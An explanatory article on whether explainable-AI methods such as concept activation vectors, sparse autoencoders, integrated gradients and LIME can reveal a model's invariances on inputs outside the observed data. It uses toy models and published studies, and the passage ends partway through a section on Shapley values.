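# Can explanation methods reveal a model's invariances outside the data it was observed on?

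## What an invariance is, and what the data leave open

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a list of probabilities. Many different inputs lead to the same output. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits may return "3" for both a wide three and a narrow one. Researchers call a change to the input that leaves the output the same an *invariance* of the model. Engineers want some invariances, but others are accidents of training that go unnoticed until an input exposes them.

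Explainable AI tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs, and most of its methods identify what an output depends on. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, proposed looking instead for what the model ignores. Engineers who understand a problem build models that ignore what is irrelevant to it, so finding out what a finished model ignores reveals something about how it solves the problem.

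A dataset covers only a tiny part of the input space. There are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format used in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. The model gives an output for every possible image, so it is either invariant or not around each one, but explanations start from a limited set of examples. Can such explanations, or methods built to replace them, show what a model ignores where there is no data?

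### Invariances and equivalence classes

A model f is invariant under a transformation T of its input, such as a quarter turn of an image, if f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) gives the definition in this form. If a rotation leaves the output unchanged on ten thousand test images but changes it on some image nobody has tried, the model is invariant under that rotation on the test images, but not in the sense defined here, which covers every input.

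Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez loosen the definition by letting the set of harmless transformations differ from one input to the next. For example, widening the lower stroke of a 3 may leave it a 3, but the same change makes no sense for a 1. The looser definition is useful because the transformations a model has learned to ignore will often depend on the input in this way and have no simple name like "rotation".

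The *equivalence class* of an input x is the set of all inputs that the model maps to the same output as x, written [x] = {z : f(z) = f(x)} in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025). Some papers call it a fiber or a level set. Every input belongs to exactly one class, and a transformation T is an invariance exactly when it maps every input to a member of that input's own class. *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* (2016) concludes that learning all of a classifier's invariances amounts to learning the classifier itself, up to the names of the labels. A short list of named invariances, such as rotation, colour and background, is therefore only a partial description.

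"The same output" also needs a definition. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish inputs that share the activations of some internal layer, inputs that share the logits (the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities), and inputs that share only the winning label. Inputs with the same activations have the same logits, and inputs with the same logits have the same label, so each set of inputs contains the previous one. Someone who reports that a model ignores the background should say which of these they mean.

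*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) uses an even narrower definition. The class of an input x contains only the inputs connected to x by a path on which the output never changes. For f(x) = x², the inputs 3 and −3 have the same output, but every path between them passes through other outputs, so they fall into separate classes. This matters in practice because a method that moves away from a known input while keeping the output fixed will never reach inputs that share the output but have no such path to the starting point.

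Models seldom satisfy any of these equations exactly after training, so Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measure how far a model falls short. They apply every transformation in a set (in their experiments, eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees) to a sample of inputs, then average the distance between each output and the mean output over the transformations. They deliberately tie the measure to a particular data distribution because a user may care only about inputs the model will receive in practice. That is reasonable for a user, but a perfect score on one distribution doesn't constrain the model anywhere else.

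An invariance can also come from the architecture, in which case it holds for every input. The simplest way to build one in is to average a network's outputs over rotated copies of the input. For any network f, with R a quarter turn, the new model is ¼[f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)]. Rotating the input by a quarter turn only reorders the four terms, so the sum doesn't change. This invariance is *built-in*, whereas a *learned* invariance comes from training, typically because the engineers included rotated copies of the training images. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) compares both kinds of network and finds that learned invariance depends strongly on the input data, which makes the networks that rely on it less reliable.

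### The model's invariances and the task's

A model can be invariant to changes that should affect its output. Jacobsen and colleagues express this with an *oracle* o, which stands for the right answer, such as the label a person would give. A change to the input is a nuisance if it leaves o the same and semantic if it alters o. An ideal classifier would be invariant to all nuisance changes and no semantic ones.

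Real classifiers fall well short of that. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed a set of visibly different images for which a competitive network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, returns exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes. Attempts to make models more robust can make this worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) finds that models defended against small pixel changes are more vulnerable than undefended ones to an attack that changes what an image shows but not the model's prediction. In one example, a small alteration turns a handwritten 3 into an image labelled 5.

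Whether f(Tx) equals f(x) depends only on f. The oracle matters only when judging whether the invariance is desirable. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that work on explanation often confuses explaining the model's prediction with explaining the real-world quantity it predicts, and they trace many disputes about where to sample inputs to this confusion. A doctor who wants to learn about a disease has good reason to sample inputs that resemble real patients, but an auditor who wants to know what the model will do has no such reason.

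### Two ways of being outside the data

The *observed region* is the part of the input space that the available data cover, and the *unobserved region* is the rest. The unobserved region contains two very different kinds of input.

Some inputs outside the observed data are natural inputs of a new kind, such as photographs from a new camera, or pictures of clothes shown to a model that has only seen digits. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that as networks trained on rotated MNIST digits, their predictions became steadier under rotation of the digits but less steady under rotation of images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Kvinge and colleagues found that invariance carried over mildly to ordinary images with common corruptions. For images from an entirely different domain, they warn that an output may stay the same under rotation because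 the model hardly reacts to anything there. Such a model still satisfies f(Tx) = f(x), but this tells a user little about rotation.

The rest, which makes up nearly all of the volume, consists of inputs that resemble no natural data, such as static or images that an attacker has tuned pixel by pixel. Many methods exclude these by design. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) start from an internal representation and generate the various images that could have produced it. They aim to generate only images that are likely under the training distribution, and they list adversarial images among those they want to exclude. Benfenati and colleagues search the model's input space freely, then bring the result back to a region defined by the original inputs. Both restrictions make the results readable to people, but the results then cover only part of what the model treats as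 the same.

An answer that holds for new natural inputs may therefore fail for unnatural ones, and vice versa. A hospital that buys a new scanner needs to know about new natural inputs, while anyone who expects an attacker needs to know about both kinds.

### Where explanations take in data

An *attribution method* scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to an output. All attribution methods use the input being explained. According to *CRAFT* (2022), the earliest one, saliency, uses only that input and takes the gradient of a class score with respect to its pixels. Other methods use additional points. Integrated gradients works along the path between the input and a baseline, which is a reference input with, for example, every value at zero. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. LIME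 samples many nearby inputs and fits a linear model to the outputs. Freiesleben and König object that many of these additional points lie where the model has seen no data. Attribution methods therefore need few examples, and several already evaluate the model outside the data, though usually not far outside it and not to find invariances.

A *concept-based method* explains outputs through concepts, which people specify ("stripes", "grass") or an algorithm extracts, usually as directions in the model's activations. The method learns or labels its concepts from a set of examples called a *probe dataset*. *CRAFT* notes that an early method needs a hand-curated database of images for each concept. Later methods find concepts by factorising the activations, which removes the need for labelling but still requires images to produce those activations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability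 Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) writes a concept-based explanation as e(x) = c[h(x)], where h(x) is the model's internal representation of the input x and c is a classifier that detects the concept in it. Two inputs with the same h(x) therefore get the same explanation, however different they look.

A complete concept-based explanation implies that the model's prediction is invariant to certain changes, including on inputs that the probe dataset does not contain. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) assumes that only concepts shared with the human user drive an interpretable model's prediction. Any change to the input that leaves all of those concepts unchanged must therefore leave the prediction unchanged too. If "apple" is the only concept involved, for example, turning the apple upside down should not change the prediction.

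### Three models that agree on the data

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose that inputs have two features, x1 and x2. In all the available data x2 is 0, while x1 ranges between 0 and 1, so the observed region is a short line segment in a plane. Three models fit the data equally well:

- Model A returns x1.
- Model B returns x1 + 5·x2.
- Model C returns x1 + ReLU(x2 − 2), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero.

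Model A's output does not depend on x2, and its equivalence classes are vertical lines. Model B's output depends on x2 everywhere, and its classes are slanted lines. Model C's output depends on x2 only when x2 is above 2. Above 2, its classes bend to the left, because x1 must decrease by as much as x2 increases to keep the output constant.

The three models give identical outputs on the data, so testing them there cannot tell them apart. The gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each feature, is (1, 0) for A, (1, 5) for B and (1, 0) for C at every data point. It distinguishes B from the other two because it describes a tiny step off the segment as well as along it. Neither the gradient nor higher derivatives at these points can distinguish A from C, because the two functions are identical wherever x2 is below 2.

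The match is exact because a ReLU is flat below its threshold. If the smooth function softplus, log(1 + e^(x2−2)), replaced the ReLU, the second component of C's gradient at the data would be about 0.12. With the threshold at 10 instead of 2, it would be below 0.0001. In both cases the slope approaches 1 as x2 grows, but we couldn't infer this from the gradient value alone.

Distinguishing C from A requires querying the model at a point where x2 is above 2, or reading the formula. A query at x2 = 1 is not enough, and someone who can only query the model does not know that the threshold is 2. Even if every query up to x2 = 100 agrees with A, the model could still have a threshold at 101. The example gives four levels of access to a model.

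| Level of access | What it yields in the example | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on data | At (0.5, 0): 0.5 from all three | Nothing |
| Gradients on data | (1, 0), (1, 5), (1, 0) | B from A and C |
| Queries off data | At (0.5, 3): 0.5, 15.5, 1.5 | All three, if a query goes far enough |
| Weights | The three formulas | All three, everywhere |

Recording activations on the data, like computing gradients there, uses access to the model's internals, but only at observed inputs. In model C, the activations would show an internal unit that is zero on every example. This would suggest that the model contains something the data don't activate, but would give at most a hint about what it does.

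The levels of access are not strictly ordered. A customer who uses a model over the internet can query it on any input but cannot see its gradients or weights. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a method that works under this restriction. It uses only a single unit's responses to search for very different images to which the unit responds alike, partly so that neuroscientists can apply it to living neurons. The weights contain all the information in principle, but being able to read invariances from three short formulas is weak evidence that one can read them from a large network. Kvinge and colleagues point out that there is no systematic procedure for checking a nonlinear function for such symmetries. One can check layer by layer, and if every layer respects the symmetry, so does the whole network, but a failed check is inconclusive because a network can be invariant even when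 its layers are not.

Trained networks can behave like the three models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested strings such as ")(", which have matching counts but incorrect nesting. Many networks fell into two clusters, one following the counting rule and the other the nesting rule. The clusters differ in an invariance, because reordering the symbols can change the output of a network that checks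 nesting but not of one that counts.

The networks in a small third cluster classified the new strings by their first symbol alone. They cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it would have misclassified half of the negative examples. They therefore acquired an invariance to the later symbols away from the data, whereas Model C loses an invariance there.

Competing explanations of a single model can be as hard to tell apart as competing models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model that may use profession as a proxy for gender or may use gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, and only their different predictions for inputs outside the training distribution can distinguish them.

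### The main views

Researchers disagree about how much explanations can reveal about a model's invariances outside the observed data. The most cautious view is that they reveal nothing there, because a method that learns from observed examples describes the model only where those examples lie. Others, including Benfenati and colleagues, think explanations can reach further if they query the model and use its responses to guide the search. Li and colleagues argue that a model's internals, observed on the data, can predict its behaviour elsewhere even without such queries. On a stricter view, the only acceptable evidence is a proof from the weights or an architecture that guarantees the invariance by construction. Freiesleben and König grant that probing a model off the data can help with debugging and robustness checks, but they hold that for most other purposes the resulting explanations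 have no clear meaning, because there was never good reason to rely on the model's outputs there.

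## The case that concept-based explanations stop where the data stop

Let S be the set of inputs on which an explanation method runs a model, and suppose the method uses only the model's behaviour on S. If two models, f and g, behave identically on S, the method has the same information about both and so produces the same explanation for both. If f is invariant to some change outside S and g is not, nobody can tell from the explanation which model has the invariance.

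The argument appears valid, so any weakness must be in its assumptions. Such pairs of models may not exist, or concept-based methods may use more than the model's behaviour on their examples.

### Two networks that agree on every example

Such pairs are easy to build. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described the full set of weights with which a two-layer linear network fits its training data equally well. Part of the freedom they found carries over exactly to networks with ReLUs. A network starts by multiplying the input x by a matrix of weights W. Suppose that some direction u in the input space is perpendicular to every input in the data, so that u·x = 0 throughout. Adding c·uᵀ to W, for any vector c, gives

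(W + c·uᵀ)x = Wx + c(u·x) = Wx

for every x in the data. The first layer's values stay the same, so everything computed from them stays the same too. On an input that does have a component along u, the first layer's values shift by c times that component, and c can be as large as one likes.

In MNIST, for instance, the top left pixel is black (value zero) in every image. The network would process every MNIST image identically whether the weights on that pixel were all 0 or all 1,000. With weights of 0, the network is invariant to the pixel's brightness, but with weights of 1,000, brightening the pixel could change the network's prediction from 3 to 8. Models A and B from the previous section differ in this way.

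Braun and colleagues tried the alteration on two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST from eight random starting points. It did not increase the error on test images, but the altered networks made more errors when random noise was added to the images. Three other rearrangements of the weights, which preserve the network's function on all inputs, did not increase the error on noisy images. Even a crude test outside the data therefore detects a difference that an ordinary test set misses.

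The construction needs a direction that is unused in the data, and a large and varied dataset may have none. For any finite dataset, one can still add ReLU units that output zero on every example and switch on elsewhere, as in Model C.

The two members of such a pair may not be equally likely to result from training. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only by combinations of the training inputs, so the weights along an unobserved direction keep their starting values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero. Braun and colleagues show that the linear solution with the smallest weights has zero weight in unobserved directions. Someone who knows how the developers trained a model may therefore have good reason to expect an invariance there, but that reason comes entirely from the training procedure and not from the explanation.

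### Fitting and scoring a concept activation vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known concept-based method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's score for "zebra". She collects images of striped things (Kim and colleagues report experiments with as few as 30, found with a search engine) and a second set of random images. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

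Suppose the layer has only three units and the third has the same value on all of these images. The third unit doesn't help separate the two sets, so a standard classifier gives it no weight, and v might be (1, 0, 0).

Next, the analyst takes images of zebras and asks how the zebra score would change if their activations moved slightly towards "striped". For an image x with activations a, this conceptual sensitivity is

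S(x) = ∇h(a)·v,

where h is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the zebra score. If h(a) = a₁, the result is 1. If h(a) = a₁ + 5a₃, the gradient is (1, 0, 5) and the result is still 1. The analyst gets the same number for a network that depends heavily on the third unit and for one that disregards it.

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Any two sets of images yield some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

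This score is a poor guide to invariances even on the data, because it uses only the sign of S(x). A network with no sensitivity along v has S(x) = 0 everywhere, so it scores 0, as does a network in which stripes lower the zebra score of every image. A score near 0.5 may mean stripes hardly matter, or that they matter a lot but in opposite directions for different zebras.

TCAV also fully meets the sceptic's assumption, as long as S includes both the zebra images and the probe dataset. Altering the first-layer weights along an unobserved direction changes neither the recorded activations nor h, so the vector v, the sensitivities and the score are identical for the two networks. Looking deeper in the network doesn't help. The weights leading out of the chosen layer are also free along any direction that the recorded activations never occupy. Changing them along such a direction alters the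 gradient of h only where v is zero, so the sensitivities stay the same.

### Extracting concepts with a dictionary

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of, whereas dictionary methods extract candidate concepts from the activations. They approximate each recorded activation vector as a weighted sum of vectors from a fixed collection, called the dictionary, and treat each dictionary vector as a concept.

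Non-negative matrix factorisation, which *CRAFT* uses, stacks the activations of many image patches as the rows of a matrix A. It then searches for two smaller non-negative matrices, U and V, whose product is as close as possible to A. The rows of V are the concepts, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. If a unit is zero on every patch, its column in A is zero, and a concept with a positive entry there would only add error, so the best V has zeros in that column. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) describes other methods that find concepts by clustering the activations or by singular value decomposition, and these also start from the activations of a dataset.

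For language models the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of concepts, generally many more than the layer has units. An encoder turns an activation vector a into a list of concept strengths z, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds a as Dz + b, where the columns of D are the concepts and b is a constant offset. Training minimises ‖a − (Dz + b)‖² plus a penalty on the size of z.

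Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the best dictionary for an equivalent form of this objective. With the recorded activations as the columns of Ā and their concept strengths as the columns of Z̄, both after subtracting the mean, it is

D = Ā(λI + Z̄ᵀZ̄)⁻¹Z̄ᵀ,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Whatever stands to the right of Ā, each column of the result is a weighted sum of the columns of Ā. A direction in which the recorded activations never vary is therefore missing from every concept.

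Suppose a new input produces an activation that does vary in that direction. The dictionary cannot reconstruct this component, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error and leaves the best list of concept strengths unchanged. Two inputs that differ only in this component therefore have the same concepts, although the rest of the network may process them very differently. A user who monitors the reconstruction error can at least see that it is larger. A real encoder might also respond arbitrarily to the new component, since nothing in training constrained its response.

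Training on the same data does not determine which concepts emerge. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 concepts on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that the runs shared only 30 per cent of their concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for designs in which independent runs would agree, but it defines agreement for infinite data drawn from a given distribution. Finding such a design would still not establish what happens outside that distribution.

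Some procedures run the model on something new, usually to check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. Kumar and Ahuja describe several. ACE, a clustering method, greys out the pixels that belong to a concept, so the model receives altered images. *CRAFT* sets a concept's strength to zero and recomputes the output from the changed activations. This tests the later layers on activations that perhaps no image produces, but it can't detect a change to the first-layer weights, because those layers come before the intervention.

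| Procedure | What it takes from the model | Does it detect altered weights along an unobserved input direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling neurons by the images that activate them | Activations on the probe dataset | No |
| TCAV | Activations on the probe dataset, hidden-layer gradients on images of the class | No |
| Matrix factorisation, sparse autoencoders | Activations on a dataset | No |
| Deleting a concept from the activations | Outputs of the later layers on altered activations | No |
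| Greying out pixels | Outputs on altered images | Only if the grey patch has a component in that direction |

### Changing the probe dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how much the probe dataset matters in practice. They used three methods to explain a single ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, applying each method once with the 19,733 labelled images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 of Pascal.

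The simplest method fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from an image's concept labels. For an ice hockey arena, the leading concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, NetDissect, labels a neuron with the concept that best matches the images that activate it. Of the 123 neurons labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different labels. NetDissect labelled neuron 239 a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

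For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one vector per dataset for each of 32 concepts that are reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of vectors were good at identifying images with the concept, with a mean area under the ROC curve of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity below 0.09. An analyst who checked only how well the vectors classified images would have missed this difference. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, likewise conclude that a classifier's accuracy is an unreliable sign that its vector captures the intended concept.

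Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different distributions are the cause. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k, and "dog" was among the leading concepts for a corn field only when Pascal was the probe dataset. They infer that such explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. This goes a little further than the results, because two vectors can point in different directions and still lead to the same TCAV scores, and the comparison of vectors doesn't include the scores. The study does establish that these explanations are not properties of the network alone, since the network never changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data. This is sensible for explaining ordinary predictions, but it ties the explanation even more closely to the observed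 region.

Collecting more images solves only part of the problem. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of the vectors falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The vectors therefore converge as N grows, but what they converge to depends on the distribution of the examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, find that this dependence can be strong even for the images without the concept, which analysts choose rather arbitrarily. Kim and colleagues' 500 repetitions address chance variation between draws but not this dependence on the distribution.

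A combination missing from the data can also make an existing invariance look like a sensitivity. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) used generated images of simple shapes with controlled colours, textures and positions. One of the classes was "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores. In another version of the dataset, only triangles could be red. A network trained on this version had a high TCAV score for red as well, yet it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so it probably was not relying on colour. The vector for "red" also partly represented "triangle", because the data had no red squares with which to separate the two.

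*ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes a method for examining several concepts together, lists the same faults still present in current concept vectors: their scores shift with small changes to the concept's examples and with the choice of dataset, and they absorb the effects of correlated concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text

Dorrell ran the most direct test of this dependence for sparse autoencoders. He proved that an optimal dictionary must satisfy certain conditions on how its concepts occur together. For example, it can't contain one concept that is active only when another is, as "labrador" would be if "dog" were also in the dictionary. He then checked an autoencoder trained on how the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, responds to web text. Among 3,700 sufficiently active concepts, or about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on web text.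 He also found none on English Wikipedia, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One concept that was active on islands and beaches in web text was active on nested indentation in code.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, so meeting them is weak evidence that a dictionary is optimal. A dictionary that fails them no longer suits the data, and an analyst who relied on the label "islands and beaches" would misdescribe what the model does with code.

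Other results are more favorable to the method. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for concepts in the language model Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and tested them on data from other domains. Some concepts worked across the domains, but the standard search method failed to find them. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers built on an autoencoder's concepts were more accurate on unfamiliar images than classifiers built on the original activations, except when the model was a ResNet. Some concepts therefore remain useful on new natural inputs, but that doesn't mean they reveal the model's invariances there. A concept may keep tracking dogs in a new kind of photograph while the model reacts to something else in those photographs that the dictionary lacks.

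*FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to avoid using an outside dataset by training the autoencoder on text the language model generates. Its premise is that text unfamiliar to the model leads to "fake features", which reflect the dataset rather than the model. Training on generated text ties the dictionary more closely to the model, but it doesn't cover text the model would rarely produce.

### The invariance claim in a concept-based explanation

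Defenders can reply that a vector derived from a dataset can still have meaning outside it. They can point to the previous section's claim that changing an input without changing its concepts should not change the output, even for inputs nobody has seen. *The Standard Interpretable Model* turns this claim into a test.

The test compares gradients with respect to the input. If the output depends only on the concepts, any small input change that affects the output must also affect some concept, so the output's gradient must be a combination of the concepts' gradients. The measure of violation is 0 when the output's gradient lies within the span of the concept gradients and 1 when it is perpendicular to all of them. With a single concept whose gradient is (1, 0), an output gradient of (1, 0) gives 0, while (1, 5) gives about 0.96. The test can therefore detect altered input weights that TCAV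 misses, and it separates Model A from Model B at the data. It can't separate A from C because the gradients it uses can't either.

The measure gives informative results on large models, though they describe only the inputs tested. When the language model Qwen2.5 wrote out a chain of reasoning along with its answer, the violation was above 0.8, so the answer depended largely on something other than the stated reasoning. For Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 supervised concepts, the violation dropped below 0.1 with only about 500 of those concepts included.

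*The Standard Interpretable Model* proposes extending the claim to every input by building it into the architecture. If the model first computes concept scores c(x) and then computes its output from those scores alone, any two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. In controlled experiments, this architecture satisfied the condition everywhere, whereas models that only had a training penalty for violations satisfied it approximately, and only on the training distribution. One of the proposed designs also guarantees invariance along the directions the sceptic is concerned about, those in which the data do not vary. It computes each concept's direction from differences between pairs of examples, so a direction in which no two examples differ has zero weight and the model ignores it.

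The guarantee makes predictions worse. A language model that predicted words from concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model. Adding a side channel for other information closes most of the gap, but the guarantee no longer holds if the side channel is unconstrained.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that c(x) still means what people think it means. *The Standard Interpretable Model* includes an experiment in which three widely used vision-language models compared copies of an MNIST digit in increasingly strong shades of red. The models disagreed about which images were redder, and two changed their answers when the images swapped places. An output may depend only on the model's score for red, but if that score stops tracking redness on unusual images, people can't tell from the explanation which changes will leave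 the output unchanged.

Concept vectors can also test a specific invariance. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether a network treats a striped object the same wherever it appears in the image (translation invariance). They fitted one vector to images with stripes on the left and another to images with stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand vector's score often did not differ significantly from that of random vectors. They concluded that the network was not translation invariant for stripes, which was correct because they had defined the class by its position.

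This success fits the sceptic's argument. An invariance must hold for every input, so a single failure on observed data refutes it. Equal scores on the left and right would have shown only that these vectors revealed no difference on these images. Concept-based explanations can therefore rule out an invariance from the data alone, but they can't establish one that way. Even ruling it out required a probe dataset with stripes in both positions.

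A claim of the form "same concepts, same output" is evidence about the unobserved region only if the concept scores have been shown to remain meaningful there. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, make the related demand that users interpret an explanation in the context in which the method generated it. The output's dependence on the concepts also needs support beyond the examples, either from the architecture or from queries that hold the concepts fixed and change everything else as much as possible.

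Current checks of faithfulness rarely extend beyond the observed data. Kumar and Ahuja define a perfectly faithful explanation as one from which a simple formula can reproduce the model's output on every possible input. Nobody can compute an average over all images, so earlier measures averaged over a set of evaluation images. Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion tests, partly because these push inputs or activations into regions where networks behave unpredictably, although those regions are the ones at issue here. Many methods have trouble even within the observed data. Replacing concepts with random ones should make an explanation less faithful, and of the measures Kumar and Ahuja compared, only their own showed this reliably. By that measure, many methods with visually convincing concepts were unfaithful.

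*LIBERTy* (2026) comes closer to the kind of query that the claim needs. It specifies a causal model of how a text such as a CV is produced, changes one concept, such as the applicant's gender, and has a language model write the text that would have resulted. The benchmark compares a model's outputs on the two texts to get a reference value for the concept's effect, then grades explanations against that value. Across five models, the explanation methods had substantial room for improvement. Proprietary language models were also markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, which is close to a finding about an invariance. That finding came from changing the inputs and observing the outputs, and it covers realistic medical cases, CVs and accounts related to workplace violence.

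## What attribution methods can and cannot read beyond the data

Most attribution methods run the model on unobserved inputs. The argument against concept-based methods still applies to attribution methods, but the set S is larger because it includes every input the method generates. Two models that agree on all of S get the same scores. What an attribution can reveal beyond the data depends on which inputs the method uses and how it reduces the model's outputs to one number per feature.

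### Gradients and the path to a baseline

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a classifier's output at an input x₀ as

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀,

where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a class. In the three-model example, the gradient was enough to detect that Model B (x1 + 5·x2) depends on x2, but not that Model C (x1 + ReLU(x2 − 2)) does.

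*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which follow a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

or the distance the feature travels multiplied by the average slope along the way. In practice, software evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

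The line from the input to the baseline, which is often an all-black image, can pass through inputs unlike any in the data. For the input (0.5, 0) and the baseline (0, 4), the input's x2 minus the baseline's is −4. Model A has no slope in x2, so x2 gets a score of 0. Model B has a slope of 5 throughout, so the score is −20. Model C has a slope of 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average slope is 0.5 and the score is −2. The method has therefore detected C's hidden dependence on x2 at points outside the data.

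With the baseline (0, 0), x2 does not change, so its score is 0 for all three models. Integrated gradients then miss even B's dependence on x2, which the plain gradient detects. With the baseline (0, 1.5), x2's score is −7.5 for B but still 0 for C. An analyst who doesn't know about the threshold at 2 has no reason to choose 4 over 1.5 as the baseline value for x2.

Axioms don't determine the choice of baseline either. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients satisfy certain axioms. They prove uniqueness under four other sets of axioms, but their proofs cover methods that take the baseline as given.

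### Sampled neighbours and replaced features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs at sampled neighbours of the input. The linear model is sparse, and its large coefficients mark the important features, according to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). One version draws each neighbour Z from a normal distribution centred on x and chooses the coefficients w and the constant b that minimise

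E[(f(Z) − b − w·Z)²] + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on large coefficients.

The spread of LIME's samples determines how far from the input it can detect a model's behaviour. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used a variance of 0.1 per feature, a standard deviation of about 0.32. With that spread around the input (0.5, 0), fewer than one sample in a billion would have x2 above 2, so LIME would almost never distinguish C from A. With a standard deviation of 2, about 16 per cent of the samples would pass that threshold. Without the penalty, C's coefficient for x2 would then be about 0.16, small enough that a sparse model might drop it.

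*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the features, which join one at a time in some order R. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when i joins, over all n! orders of the n features:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)],

where S_R contains the features that joined before i.

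A model needs a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires filling in the features outside S. *Marginal* replacement, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], draws their values from the data without regard to the known features, which can produce combinations that never occur. *Conditional* replacement, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], draws them only from cases that match the known features, so it stays within the data distribution.

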